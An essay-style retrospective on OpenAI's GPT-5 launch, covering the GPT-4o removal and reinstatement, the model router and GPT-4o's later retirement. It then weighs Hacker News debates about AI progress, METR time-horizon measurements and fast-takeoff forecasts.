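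Later research suggests that people had several reasons for wanting to keep GPT-4o. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) examined 1,482 posts from the #Keep4o campaign. Only 402 (27%) expressed attachment to the model as a companion or something similar. Others came from people who had built their work around GPT-4o's habits, or who objected on principle to losing the choice. A larger study, *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026), sorted roughly 57,000 posts by theme and likewise found complaints about routing, notice periods and trust in OpenAI alongside accounts of what GPT-4o had meant to people. Posts under a campaign's hashtag come from its keenest supporters, so if even they wrote mostly about other things, Hacker News was wrong to treat the campaign as mainly about AI boyfriends.

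*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) tested the campaigners' claim that GPT-4o's successors were colder and did not find a difference in empathy. Users may still have noticed a real change, since two models can score the same on a clinical empathy scale and differ in manner.

### The reversal

At about noon in California on Friday 8 August, Altman announced during a question-and-answer session on Reddit that GPT-4o would return. More concessions followed over the next four days. *ChatGPT's Model Picker Brings Back 4o Model Alongside New GPT-5 Controls* (Thurrott) and *ChatGPT brings back GPT-4o, boosts limits after GPT-5 rollout backlash* (Neowin) describe them.

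| Date (August 2025) | Change | Who benefited |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | Altman promised to restore GPT-4o and double GPT-5's usage limits | Plus subscribers ($20 a month) |
| 9–10 | GPT-4o came back behind a "show legacy models" setting | Plus subscribers |
| 12 | GPT-4o returned to the main menu; a setting added o3, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 Thinking mini | All paying users |
| 12 | GPT-4.5 became available again | Pro subscribers only |
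| 12 | The menu gained Auto, Fast and Thinking options for GPT-5 | All users |

Auto, which kept the router, remained the default. According to Neowin, people who chose Thinking manually could now send 3,000 messages a week before ChatGPT switched them to a smaller model, and messages the router sent to the reasoning model did not count towards the limit. This answered most of the programmers' complaints. Free users, who had also had GPT-4o as their default before the launch, did not get it back.

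Some commenters thought this was a scheme. In frontpage's copy, eurg thought that OpenAI had planned the corrections all along, and aquietlife expected free users who missed GPT-4o to start paying. But baobabKoodaa asked why a company would spoil the launch of its new model by making people demand the old one, and nobody had a good answer. Altman called the sudden removal a mistake in a post that Platformer quotes, and he seemed surprised by how attached people were to GPT-4o.

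There is no sign that Hacker News in particular changed OpenAI's mind. Willison's post is timestamped 5:52 p.m. on 8 August, apparently in universal time, which would be 10:52 a.m. in California. The Hacker News thread about it was therefore at most about an hour old when Altman made the announcement while answering Reddit users. OpenAI itself credited Plus and Pro users who wanted more time to adapt and liked GPT-4o's "conversational style and warmth", in an explanation that NewsaHackO later quoted in frontpage's copy of the January thread.

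The restoration of o3 and the new Thinking button were closer to what Hacker News had asked for. OpenAI's staff did read the site, but people on Reddit had also complained about losing o3, so even these changes can't be traced to Hacker News.

### What became of the router

OpenAI soon also used the router to send conversations showing signs of acute distress to a reasoning model. From 3 October 2025, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, such messages went to an improved version of the fast model, GPT-5 Instant, even if the user had chosen a different non-reasoning model. A subscriber who had fought to keep GPT-4o could therefore get an answer from GPT-5 when GPT-4o's manner mattered most to them. OpenAI had a serious safety reason for this, but choosing a model no longer guaranteed an answer from it.

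In December 2025 OpenAI removed the router for free users and subscribers to its cheapest plan, who then got the fast model, GPT-5.2 Instant, unless they asked for reasoning. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits* reported, citing *WIRED*, that this affected hundreds of millions of people. A short news summary, *OpenAI Rolls Back Model Router for Free ChatGPT Users* (2025), adds that the router had raised free users' use of reasoning models from under 1% to 7% but had reduced the number of daily ChatGPT users, because people preferred speed to better answers.

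If those figures are right, both sides on Hacker News had misjudged the router's effect on free users. These users had only ever used a fast model, so the router could only lengthen their waits, not shorten them as it was supposed to. It also gave them more of the expensive answers, not cheaper ones. The cost-cutting charge fits paying users better, since many of them had been choosing reasoning models themselves.

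Plus and Pro subscribers kept the router, and OpenAI's notes still mention automatic routing for business customers in March 2026. Choosing a model by hand did not end the uncertainty. In January 2026 OpenAI reduced how long GPT-5.2 Thinking worked on its answers. It also reduced the Extended setting by mistake, and did not restore it until 4 February. Before then, fpgaminer complained, in frontpage's copy of the January thread, that GPT-5.2 often didn't think at all even in Thinking mode. OpenAI's changes may not explain the whole complaint, but they show that such suspicions sometimes had a basis.

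### GPT-4o's retirement

When GPT-4o returned to the menu in August, Altman promised that if OpenAI ever removed it, "we will give plenty of notice". On 29 January 2026 the company gave users 15 days' notice that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on 13 February. GPT-4.1, o4-mini and the original GPT-5 left on the same date. OpenAI said it was making no changes to the API at that time, but *Empathy Is Not What Changed* states that API access to GPT-4o also ended in February. The two accounts may refer to different versions of the model, since the API had offered more than one.

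The announcement had 299 points on Hacker News when frontpage copied the thread about a week later. Much of the reaction was relief or mockery. MagicMoonlight predicted that it was "really going to upset the crazies", and another user called the decision a huge net positive. A few commenters had looked at the AI-boyfriend forum more closely than people had in August. The user pxc had found a range of attitudes there, with many members treating their chatbot as interactive fiction. hamdingers considered the members' hobby weird, "but they're not stupid", and noted that they understood the technology's limits well.

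OpenAI justified the retirement by saying that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. In frontpage's copy, NitpickLawyer calculated that this could still be 800,000 people, assuming 800 million users. Another commenter's estimate of 300 million daily users would make it 300,000. Fpgaminer pointed out that every new chat opened with GPT-5.2 and that users could not change this default, so they had to select an older model each time. If OpenAI's total included free users, who could not choose GPT-4o, the percentage also understated the model's popularity among those who could. The figure is therefore poor evidence of how many people wanted to use GPT-4o.

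Some users had practical reasons to miss the older models. One had relied on GPT-4o for academic searches because its mistakes were predictable, and fpgaminer thought GPT-4.1 was the last OpenAI model that was any good at creative writing. Others asked OpenAI to publish the models so that people could run them on their own computers and not suddenly lose access again.

OpenAI gave longer notice of some later retirements. According to its notes, on 28 May 2026 it gave GPT-4.5 users 30 days' notice and o3 users 90 days'.

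## Was GPT-5 evidence that AGI was not near?

Many people on Hacker News took GPT-5's modest gains to mean that AI progress was slowing and AGI was not near. This view combined four separate claims: that GPT-5 was not AGI, that progress was slowing, that language models could never become AGI, and that a fast takeoff, in which AI rapidly improves itself, was unlikely. Each claim needs its own evidence. For example, progress could slow for a while and still lead to AGI, and a language model could become AGI without a fast takeoff.

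The claim that GPT-5 was not AGI was the easiest to defend. In OpenAI's own comparison with experts, the model fell well short of the company's definition of AGI. In *The GPT-5 Launch Was Concerning*, a blog post that got its own Hacker News thread, Charlie Meyer recalled expecting GPT-5 to be the "AGI moment". Meyer thought it stupid to conclude from GPT-5 miscounting letters in "blueberry" that AGI was never coming, but admitted that such failures raised doubts.

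Some of the disappointment was about Altman's predicted dates for AGI. In the thread on Willison's review, dingnuts complained that Altman had been promising AGI "next year" for three years. ToValueFunfetti knew of no such promise and quoted Altman's September 2024 estimate that superintelligence might be "a few thousand days" away, which is at least five years. Superintelligence is a higher bar than AGI, so the quotation didn't show whether Altman had promised AGI sooner. Even if he had, a missed date would be better evidence of his reliability than of how far away AGI was.

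### The case that progress was slowing

The simplest argument was that the improvement was small. The user ilaksh put it at "like 5%", and a commenter in the thread on Meyer's post thought GPT-4.2 would have been a fair name, given the difference between GPT-3 and GPT-4.

Meyer looked for signs of a slowdown in the launch presentation, where OpenAI announced custom colours for chats, some only for paying subscribers. Meyer thought a company adds such features when it is out of ideas. One commenter agreed, having worked at a startup where dark mode stayed at the bottom of the to-do list for four years because something else always mattered more. Another replied that OpenAI obviously had plenty of significant work left even if its core model never improved again. The colours are weak evidence of a slowdown, since the people who design a chat window do not usually train the models.

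The user morleytj made a better argument, based on GPT-5's router, which sends each question to a suitable existing model. morleytj reasoned that OpenAI would hardly spend its time on this if adding computing power still produced large gains, so the work on routing and tools suggested that the established approach was reaching its limits. But a company with hundreds of millions of users has good reason to route their questions efficiently however fast its research is going. morleytj admitted to a possible bias, having long doubted that more data and computing power would be enough for AGI.

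Later in the same exchange, morleytj suggested that performance might be rising steadily only because spending was rising much faster, which would mean diminishing returns even if no benchmark showed them. Karrot_Kream objected that much of the AI investment went into applications rather than models. Neither had figures, and morleytj said that outsiders did not have enough data to decide.

Several people answered that the comparison was unfair to GPT-5. jstummbillig listed what OpenAI had released since GPT-4, including GPT-4o and the reasoning models o1 and o3, and called the total "very much world-shattering". GaggiX thought o1 had been the revolution and GPT-5 was a more mature version of it. On this view, earlier releases had already delivered most of the improvement, and people were judging GPT-5 only by what it added.

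GPT-5 seemed an even smaller advance to people who remembered the arrival of GPT-4. In *OpenAI Progress* (2025), a Hacker News thread from nine days after the launch, simianwords called the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 the biggest of all because it turned a party trick into something "legitimately useful sometimes".

Willison said he got exactly what he had hoped for, which was models that did the same things more reliably rather than a leap. That is a good reason to like GPT-5, but it doesn't address how near AGI was.

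### The thread on Gary Marcus

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has criticised language models for years, published an essay called *GPT-5: Overdue, overhyped and underwhelming*. The Hacker News thread about it had 304 points six months later. Marcus had argued in 2022 that deep learning was hitting a wall, and he now explained that phrase as "Real progress on some dimensions, but stuck in place on others". The user mcswell summarised the essay's case that scaling alone would not produce general intelligence in two points: GPT-5 was still untrustworthy, and it was not much better than its predecessor.

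Scaling here means training bigger models on more data with more computing power. mentalgear credited Marcus with predicting its diminishing returns and language models' trouble with problems unlike those in their training data. hodgehog11 answered that the diminishing returns were too obvious to need predicting, and that Marcus had missed that there were "more axes to scale over". This reply seems right to me, though incomplete. Reasoning models are the clearest example of these other axes, because they improve with more practice on problems with checkable answers, and with more time on each question, even if the underlying model stays the same size.

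 It answers the claim that progress had stopped, though not the complaint that GPT-5 was still untrustworthy.

Several people complained that Marcus had mostly collected other people's criticisms from social media. mikert89 objected that the essay never mentioned the stronger GPT-5 Pro, which mikert89 had found far better than Claude Opus 4.1 and Grok 4 Heavy, xAI's most expensive version. mikert89 also said that Pro had fixed a bug on its first attempt that o3-pro had failed to fix the day before. w00ds asked whether Pro solved the fundamental problems that Marcus described, and p1esk replied that Marcus hadn't described any.

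Other subscribers were less impressed. A_D_E_P_T judged GPT-5 Pro at most 2% more knowledgeable than o3-pro and 5–10% more inventive, and I_am_tiberius saw no difference. In *GPT-5s Are Alive*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with mikert89, calling both Pro and GPT-5 Thinking substantial upgrades over their predecessors, but he found the fast model not much better than GPT-4o apart from its personality. People's views of progress therefore depended partly on which GPT-5 they had used, and most had not used Pro.

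### METR's two hours and 17 minutes

The most useful dispute was about a figure from METR, a nonprofit organisation that tests what AI systems can do on their own. In the thread on Willison's review, Leary cited a "METR of only 2 hours and 15 minutes" and concluded, "Fast takeoff less likely." Others asked what this meant, and wisemang had thought METR was the name of the measurement.

The number was GPT-5's time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how the organisation calculates it. METR times skilled people on tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, gives the same tasks to a model, and fits a curve to show how the model's success rate falls as the tasks take people longer. The time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. It measures how hard the tasks are, not how long the model takes. Of the tasks that took people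 between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

METR's page puts GPT-5's time horizon at about 2 hours 17 minutes. A later METR table (2026) puts it at 138 minutes, with a confidence interval of 68 to 281 minutes, and o3's at 94 minutes.

usaar333 called the result disappointing. The median forecast had been about 2.75 hours both on Manifold, a prediction market, and on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI, and usaar333 thought even that assumed a slowdown. It was not a great shock, since Manifold had implied a 35% chance of a figure this low the day before. BoiledCabbage saw the same result as proof that nothing had slowed: "Performance is doubling roughly every 4-7 months. That trend is continuing. That's insane."

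Both could cite the number because they had different trends in mind. METR had found a doubling time of about seven months since 2019, but its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) noted that capabilities might have advanced faster recently. Each trend gives a prediction for GPT-5, which came out 113 days after o3.

| Basis | GPT-5's time horizon |
|---|---|
| o3's horizon, doubling every 7 months | 2 hours 16 minutes |
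| Median forecast | About 2 hours 45 minutes |
| o3's horizon, doubling every 4 months | 2 hours 59 minutes |
| METR's measurement | 2 hours 18 minutes (1 hour 8 minutes to 4 hours 41 minutes) |

GPT-5's result almost exactly matched the slower trend and was well below the faster one. But the confidence interval includes every figure in the table, so the measurement was too imprecise to show which trend was right, and Leary's inference about takeoff depended on that difference. In January 2026 METR re-estimated GPT-5 on a larger set of tasks and got 214 minutes, with an interval of 117 to 480. Its estimate for o3 rose less, to 121 minutes, which put the growth between the two models closer to the four-month trend.

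The same measurements support the argument that GPT-5's gains over GPT-4 had arrived gradually, through intermediate models. On METR's original tasks, GPT-5's time horizon was about 26 times GPT-4's, and o3 had already reached 17 times. Wikipedia's *METR* lists GPT-3 at nine seconds, which makes GPT-4's horizon about 36 times GPT-3's. By this measure, the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was far too large for the name GPT-4.2, though somewhat smaller than the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4.

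### What happened to the trend

For a couple of months, the case for a plateau looked stronger. METR measured Anthropic's next model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, at 122 minutes, slightly below GPT-5. In a LessWrong discussion started by tdko, one participant concluded that the "faster exponential" some people had expected "did not hold up", but said new results might soon prove this wrong. Another objected to comparing different companies' models, because Anthropic's and OpenAI's had each improved on their own predecessors.

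New results proved it wrong. The next table starts from METR's revised figure for GPT-5, 3 hours 34 minutes, and compares later models with each trend's projections. The measurements come from Wikipedia's list and all use the same set of tasks.

| Model | Released | Measured horizon | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 4 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 h 20 min | 4 h 48 min | 6 h 0 min |
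| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 6 h 34 min | 5 h 18 min | 7 h 8 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 11 h 59 min | 6 h 28 min | 10 h 5 min |

In August 2025 falcor84 suggested that AI would be much closer to doing economically valuable work once it could handle a task as long as an eight-hour shift, and guessed that this would happen in 2027. Opus 4.6 passed eight hours in February 2026. However, METR warns that its tasks are tidier than real jobs and need less background knowledge, so an eight-hour horizon does not mean a model can do a professional's day of work.

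A longer comparison, over 15 months, gives much the same answer. From the 2.25 hours that commenters quoted for GPT-5, the time horizon would grow to about 10 hours if it doubled every seven months and about 30 if it doubled every four. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models. That implies a doubling about every 4.2 months, or every 5.1 months from METR's revised figure for GPT-5. The comparison is rough because the 2026 tasks were new and harder, but from either starting figure, growth was faster than the long-term trend that GPT-5 had seemed to match.

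The exact time horizons, in hours, are less reliable than their rate of growth. METR (2026) warned in March that its estimates were often uncertain by a factor of two in either direction. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that allowing for errors in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 but changed the doubling time by no more than 10%.

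Commenters also doubted whether the test measured anything that mattered. oblio was not convinced that it was the "be-all, end-all", and andrepd thought that people could barely measure performance objectively. METR's own work gave them some support. In its early 2025 trial, AI tools made experienced programmers 19% slower, although the programmers believed they were working faster. In November 2026, *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) added further support by comparing extrapolations of METR's results with data on how OpenAI and Google used AI internally. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's real ones and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations predicted. This is good evidence against reading the benchmark as a measure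 of ordinary work, though Naam still called the real capabilities impressive.

Forecasts made around the time of GPT-5 mostly underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with 18 months of progress. The general public and superforecasters (people with strong records at predicting world events) underestimated AI the most. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred, while company leaders were only slightly too optimistic. Todd had also been too cautious, predicting a score of 32% by the end of 2026 on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, but models reached 94% by September.

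Some Hacker News users remained sceptical. In a May 2026 thread, one asked where AI had delivered anything, apart from the stock market. The only plausible case they could think of was software, but in their experience teams that used to ship working programs now shipped broken ones. That experience is compatible with rapid progress in the models, since a team can use a capable tool badly.

### Models that do not learn

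The claim that language models can never become AGI did not depend on GPT-5's scores. In the thread on Willison's review, belter stated it most directly: "Nothing in the current technology offers a path to AGI." belter's reason was that a model stops changing once its training ends. Unlike a person, belter argued, it would keep nothing from years in medical school.

echoangle replied that a model could keep new knowledge as text and read it back when needed, as ChatGPT's memory feature already did in a simple way. godelski thought the amount of text would soon become unmanageable, because new information accumulates every day and a model can read only so much at once. kalb_almas pointed out that people can't hold much in mind at once either. godelski answered that human brains also keep forming new connections throughout life. echoangle never claimed that language models would become AGI,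 only that being fixed after training did not rule it out, and nobody refuted that narrower point.

A related argument in the launch thread was that language models only remix existing human knowledge and so cannot reach a new conclusion. This turned out to be wrong. In October 2026, *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, by the computer scientists Alman and Vassilevska Williams, refuted two standard assumptions about how fast computers can solve certain basic problems. An unreleased Anthropic model produced the proof, and the two researchers then simplified and strengthened it. The result does not refute belter's argument, since a model can discover something and still not learn from it. But it supports hodgehog11's warning in the Marcus thread that it was risky to say, without a mathematical proof, what language models would never do.

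Models were still weak at tasks that call for judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reported that METR had asked models to design new tests of AI, and that its staff found none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Training works best where a computer can check the answer, which helps explain why models improved so much faster at mathematics and coding. This partly supports Marcus's description of progress on some dimensions and not others, though the progress was much greater than "wall" suggests.

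### Rival labs and a fast takeoff

One commenter in the launch thread argued against a fast takeoff without relying on METR. The leading models had so far been getting closer together, the commenter wrote, even though people often suggest that the first company to reach AGI will race ahead of the rest. GPT-5, Claude Opus, Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro all seemed good at much the same things. The commenter admitted that it might be "dumb to extrapolate", but had become more sceptical that one winner would take everything.

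The observation still held in November 2026, when Artificial Analysis's *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* ranked Google's new model third overall, behind one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, and about level with Anthropic's best at coding. But close competition is evidence about who will win rather than how soon AGI will arrive, since several companies could speed up together. Public models also give an incomplete picture of the race, as the proof from Anthropic's unreleased model showed.

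Others in the thread doubted that AI could speed up research much. One commenter, who had incubated eggs and injected the embryos as an intern, pointed out that a worker who never slept would not have made the eggs develop any faster. Another expected AGI to "leave humans behind very slowly", because past technological revolutions had raised productivity by only about 1.5% a year. Their opponents replied that research on algorithms happens entirely on computers and does not have to wait for biological processes. This exception matters because a takeoff would begin with AI research.

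By late 2026 there was evidence of such an acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) cited METR's estimate that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to three times. METR attributed perhaps 80% of the speed-up to AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues calculated that this was five months ahead of AI 2027, a well-known scenario of rapid takeoff that some of them had helped write. All of them now expected AI that could replace a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slowed down. The estimate covers one company and has a wide range, and a doubling of speed is far from a runaway process. Even so, a fast takeoff looked more likely in November 2026 than it had to Leary when GPT-5 came out.
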